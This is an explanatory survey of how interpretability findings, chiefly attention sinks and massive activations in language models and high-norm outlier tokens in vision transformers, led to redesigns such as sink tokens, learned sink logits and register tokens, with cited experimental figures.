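# Cases where findings about model internals changed how architectures are built

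## What counts as a finding, a redesign and an interpretable model

Interpretability is the study of which quantities a trained neural network computes between input and output, and how they produce its behavior. Developers choose a network's architecture, which is the arrangement of its mathematical operations, and its training procedure. Training then sets the weights, often billions of numbers, and nobody designs the resulting computation. Researchers have nevertheless found regularities in it. Have such findings changed how developers build later networks, and are the changed networks any easier to understand?

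Attention is the weighting that determines how much a language model draws on each piece of a text. In many models, a large share of it goes to the first word or word fragment, whatever that is, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Some developers have since changed the attention formula so that the surplus no longer has to go to a word. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this history through more than 200 studies.

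### The parts of a transformer

Most of the cases concern the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture for machine translation, and it now underlies assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and small square patches of an image in a vision transformer. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers.

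From there on the model keeps one running vector per token, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward. If h stands for the vectors on entering the layer, then

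h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

and the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have written. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to a prediction. Elhage and colleagues draw a further consequence. One could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. In that idealized picture, which leaves normalization aside, no single coordinate has any reason to stand out from the rest.

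Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token j that it may look at (in a language model, token i itself and the ones before it) and divides by the square root of d, the length of the key vectors:

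s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head sums the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of token i.

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so no setting of the scores lets the head attend to nothing. Suppose a token can attend to three others, with scores of 2.08, 0 and 0. The weights are then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering all three scores by ten, as if none of the tokens mattered much, leaves the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head can still output almost nothing, but only if the value vectors it weights heavily are close to zero or cancel each other out. Su and colleagues note that a widely discussed explanation of attention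 sinks starts from this sum-to-one rule.

The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original design, the middle vector had 2,048 numbers, four times as many as the input or output vector.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size so that its values neither grow too large nor vanish over many layers. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, as Norm(x + Block(x)), which returned the residual stream to a standard size. Many later models use the pre-norm layout, x + Block(Norm(x)), in which each layer normalizes its input but adds its unnormalized output to the stream, so the stream's size is no longer fixed. Normalization matters a good deal in some of the cases, but people who analyze models usually leave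 it out of their equations. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) omit it for clarity, though they acknowledge that stable training depends on it. Elhage and colleagues fold it into the neighboring weight matrices, which accounts for all of it except a scaling factor that varies with the input.

### State-space models

A state-space model carries a fixed-size state from token to token instead of attending to all earlier tokens. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, write such a layer, with input u and output y, as

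x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here x_i is the state after step i, a vector of m numbers, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. The matrix A governs what survives of the previous state, B what the new input adds to it, and C what the output takes from it, while D passes the input straight through. Substituting the first line into itself, with a state of zero at the start, gives

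y_i = CB u_i + CAB u_(i−1) + CA²B u_(i−2) + … + D u_i

so an input from n steps back reaches the output with the weight CAⁿB. If the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, an input from ten steps back still counts for about 0.35 of its original size. That weight depends on distance alone, and it makes no difference what the earlier token was. An attention weight depends on the content of both tokens, by way of the query and the key.

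A transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and its computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space layer's memory stays the same size however long the text gets, so the layer takes less compute to run on long texts but has to blend or overwrite what it has stored.

### Reverse-engineering and ordinary monitoring

A "finding about internals" can range from a worked-out algorithm to a curve on an engineer's dashboard. Mechanistic interpretability is at the demanding end of this range. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a programmer's attempt to recover readable source code from a compiled program. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*,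 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an analysis mechanistic only if it deals with the model's internals, not just its inputs and outputs, and supports a causal claim by intervening. A common intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes or neutralizes one component to see what changes.

Anyone who trains a large model watches internal numbers. The technical report *K2-V2* (2025) describes tracking sudden jumps in the loss (the prediction error that training reduces), the norm, or overall size, of the gradient that drives each weight update, and the norms of the weights themselves. Both *K2-V2* and the later *K2-Horizon* (2026) flag a spike wherever a standardized score passes five. Engineers can use such numbers to tell that a run is in trouble, but the numbers don't show what the network was computing when the trouble began.

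Much work falls between the two and could be classed as either. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* that the usual norms and maxima are ambiguous, since a rising value may mean healthy learning or a coming collapse. They call for diagnostics better grounded in mechanism, and the one they propose compares a layer's inputs with the direction that its weight matrix amplifies most. Meanwhile, Zhang and colleagues list "magnitude analysis", which relies on the size of internal values, among interpretability methods.

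*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies four meanings of "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal mechanism, a looser one admits any description of a model's activations or weights, and the other two depend on the research community a paper comes from. Noticing a pattern in plotted attention weights is a mechanistic finding in the looser sense but not in the strictest. If gradient norms count as well, nearly every fix for unstable training becomes an interpretability success. The number of cases therefore depends on the definition, which matters most for normalization and optimizer fixes. A sensible definition includes observations that identify a component and what it does (this head puts its weight on the first token and writes almost nothing) and excludes observations that only show some quantity has grown.

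A "redesign" is a change to the architecture or training procedure of a model that developers have not yet trained. Interpretability researchers also edit the weights of trained models and steer their activations at runtime, but these don't count as redesigns because they don't change how developers build the next model.

### How a finding and a redesign can be related

When a redesign removes or supplies exactly what a finding described, the match could have come about in three ways. The finding may have come first, and the designers cite it as their reason. The redesign may have come first, adopted because it trained faster or scored better, and the finding explains why it works. Or the two may have arisen separately, and somebody noticed the match later.

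Interpretability changed how people build models only when the finding prompted the redesign. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, counting an action if people took it in response to an insight about the model and it "would not have been taken otherwise". An explanation found after the redesign can still help the next designer decide which part of the change to keep. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding, so whether it prompted the redesign has to be judged from indirect evidence.

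Dates are the easiest evidence to get, but they are better at ruling out that a finding led to a redesign than at showing that it did. A finding that appeared after a redesign did not prompt it, unless the designers had heard of it privately. But even when the finding came first, the redesign may have had another cause. Su and colleagues date the work that exploits attention sinks from 2023, the work that explains them from 2024 and the systematic work on removing them from 2025. Explanation may have led to removal, but the dates fit equally well if engineers would have removed sinks anyway, because the extreme values that accompany them make it harder to run models in low-precision arithmetic.

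Designers' statements about their motives carry more weight, provided they name the finding and appear in the paper that presents the redesign. Fu and colleagues give such an account, explaining that they built their layer to solve synthetic tasks that earlier interpretability work had proposed as the basis of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. Even these statements call for some caution, because researchers often write the introduction after the experiments and may reconstruct a neat path from insight to design. Attribution by outsiders is weaker evidence. Orgad and colleagues state that induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, directly influenced the design of the state-space model Mamba, but whether they are right depends on what Mamba's designers wrote and did.

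An experiment can link the mechanism to the benefit. Researchers usually train models that differ in one design choice, with the same data, size and settings. They then check that the mechanism is present in one model and absent from the other, and test whether the benefit disappears when they leave out the part of the redesign that acts on the mechanism. A positive result shows that the finding correctly explains why the redesign works, but it doesn't show whether the finding prompted the redesign or only explained it later.

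Finally, adoption shows whether other developers thought the change was worth including in an expensive training run of their own. They often keep their reasons private, and citation studies only partly fill that gap. A component can also have a mixed history, in which one team picks it for its benchmark score, another explains it a year later, and a third refines it based on that explanation.

### Four senses of "more interpretable"

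People who call a redesigned model easier to interpret may mean any of four things, and a model can have one without the others.

People who call a model interpretable may mean that its attention maps are easier to read. An attention map is the grid of weights a_ij for one head, usually drawn as a heat map. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention could make models more interpretable as a side benefit, and they printed examples. Attention sinks dominate these maps and make them harder to read, which *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) lists among the sinks' practical drawbacks. Even a clean map is only a modest gain, because each weight multiplies a value vector, and a weight of 0.9 on a value near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. Sharkey and colleagues warn that studying attention patterns can often mislead.

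In a second sense, a model is more interpretable if a given computation uses fewer components. To explain a behavior, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and they can test it by ablating everything outside it. If a new model needed only ten attention heads for a computation that took forty in the old one, it would be easier to interpret in this sense. However, each of the ten heads might be harder to understand. A single head can respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, and fitting a computation into fewer heads may give each one more functions.

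The claim may also be that the standard analysis tools remain valid. This is partly a matter of software. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting transformers, needs manual adaptation to each new architecture and can then differ numerically from the original model (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). A worse problem arises when a tool runs without errors but its output no longer means the same thing. Barez and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Replacing an activation at one layer may change which blocks run in later layers, and a researcher then can't separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of the rerouting. They also consider it an open question how far methods developed on transformers carry over to state-space models.

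In the last sense, a model is more interpretable if less of its computation happens where nobody looks. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30 percent of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception, because the circuit is in the other 70 percent. Architecture matters here because researchers habitually overlook some places, such as the vector of a first token they regard as filler, the background patches of an image, and the normalization step they leave out of their equations. A redesign can help by moving computation out of these places, but it can also do harm by creating new ones.

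A redesign can improve a model in one of these senses and worsen it in another. An output gate, for example, is a learned, input-dependent factor between 0 and 1 that scales what an attention head writes. A gated head can write nothing by closing its gate, without having to put its attention on the first token, and its attention map may well be cleaner as a result. But an attention weight of 0.6 with a gate of 0.02 contributes about as much as an ungated weight of 0.012, so a researcher who looks only at the attention weights would see a strong connection between two tokens where there is hardly any.

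## Attention sinks: from observation to a changed softmax

Researchers noticed attention sinks several years before the pattern had that name. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) cites studies from 2019 that described "null attention" or a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Some of these studies concerned BERT, an early transformer in which each token can attend to the whole text. Many heads in its middle layers attended mostly to the separator between two passages, a token that carries hardly any meaning. The pattern became widely known only in 2023, when it interfered with running chatbots on very long texts.

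### When the first tokens leave the cache

A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which would keep growing throughout a day-long conversation. One way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens, say the last 1,024. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that a model's performance then collapses as soon as the first tokens are dropped.

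"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" measures the effect of dropping a text's first tokens from the cache. It uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

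The attention maps of the related Llama-2-7B suggested why. Above the bottom two layers, its heads attended heavily to the first token. If that token holds 0.9 of a head's attention and then leaves the cache, the softmax redistributes its share over the remaining tokens, and their weights rise tenfold. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training. Xiao and colleagues called these heavily attended tokens "attention sinks". By keeping a few of them in the cache, they ran existing models on texts of 4 million tokens without retraining.

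Xiao and colleagues usually keep four initial tokens, mainly because of Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 3,360 with no initial tokens, 11.88 with one, 10.51 with two and 9.59 with four. Falcon-7B, MPT-7B and Pythia-12B recovered almost completely with one. The researchers suspected that some models spread the sink over several tokens because developers cut training texts into chunks at arbitrary points, so the chunks don't all start with the same token. To test this, they trained three 160-million-parameter models from scratch: one with the standard softmax, one with 1 added to the softmax denominator, and one with the same extra learned token, a sink token, at the start of every training text. The table gives each model's perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

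| Model | No initial tokens kept | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| 1 added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the sink token needed only that token, and it did about as well as the standard model on seven benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues recommended training all future language models this way. At this size, though, the sink token improved perplexity only slightly. The standard model came within 0.04 of the same result by keeping two ordinary tokens.

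### Massive activations

A few months later, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected sinks to a few unusually large values in the residual stream. When they fed LLaMA2-7B a short sentence, the stream at a middle layer held about 40,000 values, of which at most four were enormous. The largest reached 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These massive activations appeared only on the first token and on the first period or line break, and they occupied the same two coordinates whatever the text. This differs from the idealized picture of Elhage and colleagues, in which no coordinate has any reason to stand out.

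Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five tests fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. When they instead set the massive activations to their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47. The values therefore carry almost no information about the current text, but the trained model depends on them as it would on a built-in constant.

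Massive activations produce attention sinks through normalization. Each layer rescales a token's vector before computing its key. If the token has massive activations, the rescaled vector is close to zero everywhere except in the two large coordinates, so the token's key is nearly the same in every text. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which is enough to give it a high score. The first token's value vector is also short, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream.

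*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise in a single layer, the seventh, and that the sinks appear in the next layer. The seventh layer's feed-forward block does most of the amplifying, but the learned scaling factors of the normalization step just before it also contribute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the onset of massive activations to one number in the input to this feed-forward block. Once that number is far enough beyond its normal range, the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its second weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

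### Why the attention goes to the first token

Xiao and colleagues attributed the emergence of attention sinks during training to softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one. They suggested that surplus attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. If they are right, models whose attention weights need not sum to one should not develop sinks.

Gu and colleagues ran that test on models of about 60 million parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. With the standard softmax, 18 percent of heads had one. The share fell to 0.4 percent when they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. It rose to 30 percent when they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum. Models of a billion parameters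 showed a similar drop, from 45 percent with softmax to 2.5 percent with the plain sigmoid. Because plain sigmoid weights have no fixed total, Gu and colleagues had to rescale them afterwards to compute the measure. Still, the difference between the two sigmoid versions is hard to explain by anything except the sum-to-one rule.

In a further experiment, each head had an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The extra key took the large share of attention in 73 percent of heads, no head had a sink on the first token, and the massive activations disappeared. Adding an extra value without a key changed nothing. So the first token had been absorbing surplus attention, which went to the extra key once that better option was available.

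The sum-to-one rule does not explain why heads so often have nothing to contribute. Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads protect the model from over-mixing. Attention averages the vectors of different tokens, and if a deep network does this at every layer, the vectors can become too similar for the model to distinguish. A head that attends to a first token with a tiny value vector barely changes the other tokens' vectors. Barbero and colleagues describe such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token, a fixed marker that many developers put before every text.

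Barbero and colleagues' account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They trained 120-million-parameter models on the same amount of data, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces formed practically no sinks, and the share of heads with a sink grew with length until it levelled off. Gu and colleagues had likewise found that restricting attention to a small window prevents sinks. In the three Llama 3.1 models, using a stricter threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46 percent of heads at 8 billion parameters, 73 percent at 70 billion and 78 percent at 405 billion.

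The evidence on size is less solid than these three numbers suggest. Gu and colleagues saw sinks strengthen with size in only one of five model families, Pythia, though they used their lower threshold. A more direct test by Barbero and colleagues is also open to doubt. They changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", which disturbed the other tokens' vectors much more when they had removed the start token. Over-mixing would have this effect, but a model that has always seen a start token may also malfunction without one. When they removed the fixed start token from a small model of their own, its loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

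Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. This can hold only for softmax attention, since Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models reached a similar loss with hardly any sinks. A sigmoid head can limit mixing by giving every token a low weight. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Over-mixing helps explain why heads stay idle much of the time, and idle softmax heads produce sinks because their weights must sum to one.

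A third account deals with the choice of token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from causal masking, the restriction that a token in a language model can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector, undiluted. Every other token gets an average over several value vectors, and averages of differing vectors are shorter. Suppose all value vectors have length one and share a common component of size α, while the rest of each points in a random direction. A token that spreads its attention with weights p_i then receives a vector whose expected squared length is

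α² + (1 − α²) Σ_i p_i²

For the first token, the sum and the squared length are both 1. With α = 0.5, a token that attends equally to four tokens has a squared length of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues measured an average length of 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token at index 64. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers detect this difference and amplify it into a very large vector with a fixed direction, which later heads can reliably find.

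This circuit does not rely on the meaning of the first token, so a sink should form even without a start token. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token in Llama-3.1-8B, sinks weakened in the first two layers, but from the third layer on, 95.35 percent of heads still had a sink, compared with 95.4 percent with the token. Peng and colleagues also cite an intervention by Li and colleagues, who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by stopping it from attending to anything before it. The account also fits an earlier observation by Gu and colleagues that the sink in LLaMA models disappears when a text consists of one repeated token. An average of identical vectors is no shorter than a single one, so vector length no longer distinguishes the first token from the rest.

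Mistral-7B is an exception. Without its start token, the share of heads with a sink dropped from 87 to 2 percent, and its loss improved slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's sliding attention window, which the first token soon falls outside, so that the model learned to recognize the start token rather than its position. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, the sink moved to the second position, and when they put the same token in the second or third position of every text, it moved to that token. BERT has sinks without any causal mask. Masking thus explains how most language models single out the first token, but networks without this cue form sinks using other cues.

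### The sink logit

The first people to change the softmax because of idle heads were trying to compress models. Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, which is difficult when some values are very large. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If these levels have to cover the range from −2,622 to 2,622, they are about 20 apart, and an ordinary value of 0.2 rounds to zero.

In *Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (2023), Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort traced such outliers to attention heads that should leave the residual stream unchanged. Because a softmax weight can get close to zero but never reach it, such a head can improve only by widening the gap between the sink's score and all the others, and training keeps enlarging the values that produce this gap. They proposed a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly beyond the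 range from 0 to 1 and cuts off what falls outside, so that a weight can be exactly zero at a finite score. They also proposed an output gate as an alternative.

Also in 2023, Evan Miller proposed a simpler change in a blog post titled "Attention Is Off By One". Xiao and colleagues, who cite the post, describe it as a response to the same trouble with quantization outliers. Miller adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

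weight_j = exp(z_j) / (1 + Σ_k exp(z_k))

where z_j is the head's score, or logit, for token j. The weights can now sum to less than one. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the result is the same as placing an extra token in front of the text whose key and value are both zero. This was the second model in their experiment, and it still leaned on ordinary initial tokens.

The later version replaces Miller's constant with a learned number s for each head, the sink logit:

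weight_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(s) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

Miller's formula is the case s = 0. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes an implementation in which the model computes an ordinary softmax over the real tokens plus the sink, then discards the sink's share before multiplying the remaining weights by the value vectors. It does not scale those weights back up, so the head's output shrinks.

If three irrelevant tokens each have a logit of 0, the plain softmax gives each of them a third of the attention. With a sink logit of s = 4, the denominator is exp(4) + 3, or about 57.6, so the three tokens together get 3/57.6, about 5 percent, and the head outputs almost nothing. If one token is relevant and its logit rises to 8, the real tokens' terms sum to about 2,983, compared with 54.6 for the sink. The real tokens then get about 98 percent of the attention, and the head works almost normally.

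Miller's constant would leave the three irrelevant tokens with 3/4 of the attention. To get them down to 5 percent, the head would have to lower each of their logits to about −4, which works because, unlike in the plain softmax, the overall level of the scores now matters. With a learned s, the head does not have to produce this offset through its queries and keys, but the problem returns in long texts. With s = 4 and a thousand irrelevant tokens at logit 0, those tokens would still get 95 percent of the attention, so the head must also learn to score irrelevant tokens well below zero.

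Like the first token in an ordinary model, the sink logit takes up attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. But an ordinary sink's score is the product of a query and a key, so it varies from token to token, while s is the same for every token a head processes. An ordinary sink also adds a little to the output, whereas the sink logit adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that sink tokens add nearly the same small vector to every later token, and that the model comes to rely on it. They therefore tried a fuller replacement, giving each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and an extra learned value. This removed the massive activations, which remained in a GPT-2 model with a sink token. Both models performed as well as the standard one.

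It is unclear how much the missing value matters. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) examines gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with sink logits, and still finds sinks on its start token, stronger in some layers than in others. The paper hypothesizes that a sink logit without a value cannot supply the constant, so the model still uses massive activations for it. Results from Gu and colleagues' small models suggest otherwise, since an extra key with a value of zero was enough to remove both the massive activations and the sink on the first token. But the extra key's score depended on the query, unlike a sink logit, and gpt-oss-20b is hundreds of times larger than those models.

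### Which designers cite the finding

The finding almost certainly prompted the redesign for both the sink token and the extra key and value. Xiao et al. and Sun et al. each made the observation, built a model around it and reported both in a single paper. Sun et al. also suggest that attention maps without sinks might be easier to interpret. However, these were small experimental models, and the researchers who changed the architecture were the same ones who had studied its internals.

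OpenAI, which had not discovered attention sinks, adopted the sink logit in a large released model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this learned term in the softmax denominator in one sentence, which likens it to off-by-one attention and to attention sinks, with a reference for each, and says that it "enables the attention mechanism to pay no attention to any tokens". Research on sinks had identified the same purpose, but the model card says only that the term is similar to the earlier work, not that the idea came from there. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) presents sinks as the motive and adds that the change reportedly made training more stable, though the model card's account of the architecture does not mention stability.

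The order of events is another reason not to give Xiao and colleagues all the credit. Miller's formula, a softmax with an extra term in the denominator, was already available when they published, and it addressed a problem with quantization. It would have existed without their work on streaming, though perhaps fewer developers would have taken an interest in it. The formula depended on an earlier finding that heads with nothing to contribute produce extreme values. That finding identifies a component and what it does, so it counts as a finding about internals, even though its purpose was to make models smaller rather than easier to understand.

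Peng and colleagues drew the opposite practical conclusion from their analysis of the circuit, that the sink should form sooner. They used that analysis to design two changes to training that add no parameters. One drops the prediction at the start token from the loss, so that this position is free to serve as a sink. The other reserves a few coordinates of the residual stream for the first token and blocks it from using the rest, which builds in what the model would otherwise have to learn. Both changes improved on the standard transformer in their experiments.

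## Register tokens in vision transformers

In a language model, the attention sink usually falls on the first token. An image has no such starting point, and every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other patch. Large vision transformers still develop a few tokens with oversized vectors that attract a disproportionate share of attention. These tokens belong to image patches, mostly in the background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced a practical failure to these tokens and changed the architecture to remove them. Their work is the best-documented case of a finding about internals leading to a redesign.

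### Why DINOv2 failed at finding objects

A vision transformer usually processes a class token alongside the image patches, and this token's final vector summarizes the whole image. DINO, a 2021 vision transformer that learns from unlabeled images, became known for its readable attention maps because the class token's attention in the last layer tends to cover the main object. LOST, an object-discovery method from the same year, uses DINO's features to draw boxes around objects without labeled examples.

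*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) describes how LOST locates an object in an image. LOST compares the vectors of all pairs of patches and counts how many others each patch resembles. It starts from the patch with the fewest matches, assuming that an object covers less of the picture than the background, and adds similar patches that also have few matches. It then draws a box around the connected region that resembles this set. A background patch with an abnormal vector also has few matches, so LOST may start there and miss the object.

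LOST correctly located an object in 61.9 percent of the images in VOC 2007, a standard set of photographs, when it used DINO's features. DINOv2, the 2023 successor, did well at estimating depth and at segmentation (dividing an image into labeled regions). But LOST scored only 35.3 percent when Darcet and colleagues ran it on a DINOv2 model they had trained themselves.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports isolated spikes in the background areas of DINOv2's attention maps. Similar spikes appeared in DeiT-III, which learns from labeled images, and in OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned images, but not in DINO. The patches at the spikes had output vectors about ten times as long as the others. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm between 0 and 100, while 2.37 percent exceeded 150. The two groups were far enough apart that the paper used 150 as a cutoff.

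These outliers became distinct from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training run. They appeared in the three largest of six DINOv2 model sizes. Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbors before the first layer and found that the outliers mostly arose on patches that closely resembled their neighbors, where the model could discard the local content and lose little information about the image.

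### What the outlier tokens hold

Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that make a prediction from one token's output vector, and found that the outliers had lost much of their local information. One probe predicted where in the image the token came from, and was right for 41.7 percent of normal tokens and 22.8 percent of outliers. Another reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.4 for normal tokens and 25.2 for outliers.

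Outlier tokens were much better than normal tokens for classifying the whole image. A probe given a single patch token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1 percent of the time when the token was an outlier and 17.1 percent when it was normal. With the class token, accuracy was 87.3 percent. The gap between outlier and normal tokens varied by image collection, from 85.2 against 10.8 percent for car models to 69.0 against 65.8 percent for ImageNet, a large general collection.

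Darcet and colleagues hypothesized that large, sufficiently trained models reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They considered this harmful only because it displaced the local information in those tokens.

### Adding registers

If the hypothesis is right, a model with spare tokens should not repurpose its patch tokens. Darcet and colleagues therefore added a few tokens with learned starting values to the input and discarded them at the output. They called these tokens registers, like the small storage locations where a processor keeps intermediate results. They usually used four registers, which add less than 2 percent to the computation.

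The researchers trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers. Each table cell gives the score without registers, then with them. The LOST columns show the percentage of images with a correctly located object, the segmentation column shows how well predicted regions overlap with true ones on ADE20k, and the last column shows a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | LOST, VOC 2007 | LOST, VOC 2012 | LOST, COCO | Segmentation | ImageNet |
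|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 78.2 → 78.1 |
| DINOv2 | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 84.3 → 84.8 |

Adding registers removed the high-norm patches in all three models, and a single register was enough to clear the visible spikes from DINOv2's attention maps. DINOv2's score for object discovery with LOST on VOC 2007 rose by 20 points, though it stayed below DINO's 61.9. Segmentation and classification improved little or not at all.

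Adding registers removed OpenCLIP's outliers, but the model did slightly worse with LOST on all three datasets. Darcet and colleagues point out that they ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors, and that its value matrix already filters out the outliers. This explains why registers did not improve the results, but not why the results got slightly worse.

A further probe suggests the registers took over the outliers' role. In a model without registers, the aircraft probe was right 73.3 percent of the time with an outlier and 15.5 percent with a normal patch. In a model with one register, the outliers were gone, and the probe was right 71.1 percent of the time with the register and 14.5 percent with a normal patch.

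The finding very probably prompted the redesign. The paper that introduced registers gives the outliers as the reason for adding them, and the new tokens behaved as its hypothesis predicted. All four authors had also worked on DINOv2, so they were in a position to correct the fault they had found. They acknowledge that *Memory Transformer* (2020) had already added such tokens to translation models. Their finding gave vision researchers a reason to include the tokens from the start of training, and later models such as *DINOv3* (2025) and *ViT-5* (2026) include four registers as standard.

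### Moving the outliers without retraining

Darcet and colleagues did not explain how the outliers arise, and Jiang and colleagues found part of the mechanism. In a base-size OpenCLIP model, the outliers appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons (single values in the middle vector of that block) are consistently and strongly active at the outlier positions. The massive activations in Qwen3-4B arise in a similar way.

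Jiang and colleagues selected ten such neurons from the early layers, copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The outlier then appeared on the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moved there too. The same procedure with random neurons did not move the outlier. In a large DINOv2 model, they moved the outliers with 45 neurons.

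They then moved the outliers out of the image by appending an untrained token of zeros and redirecting the neurons' activity to it. With this test-time register, LOST's score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8 percent for DINOv2, compared with 56.2 percent for the published model with trained registers. OpenCLIP's score barely changed, from 30.8 to 30.9 percent. Segmentation with DINOv2 improved from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as with trained registers.

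When Jiang and colleagues silenced the neurons instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 percent. The model needs the large activations somewhere, but they do not have to be in the image tokens. Test-time registers provide stronger causal evidence than the original comparison, though they are not a redesign. DINOv2 got most of the improvement it gets from trained registers, even though the weights stayed the same and only the outliers moved.

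A cleaner attention map does not necessarily outline an object better. Jiang and colleagues used the class token's attention map to mask the main object and measured the mask's overlap with the true outline. The overlap was 38.3 percent for plain DINOv2, 38.9 with a test-time register, and only 33.9 with trained registers, although the model with trained registers assigned more pixels correctly (91.4 against 87.6 percent). The published models with and without trained registers come from separate training runs, so registers may not account for all of this difference. Jiang and colleagues worked mostly with two models and did not examine whether attention layers or position encodings also help create the outliers.

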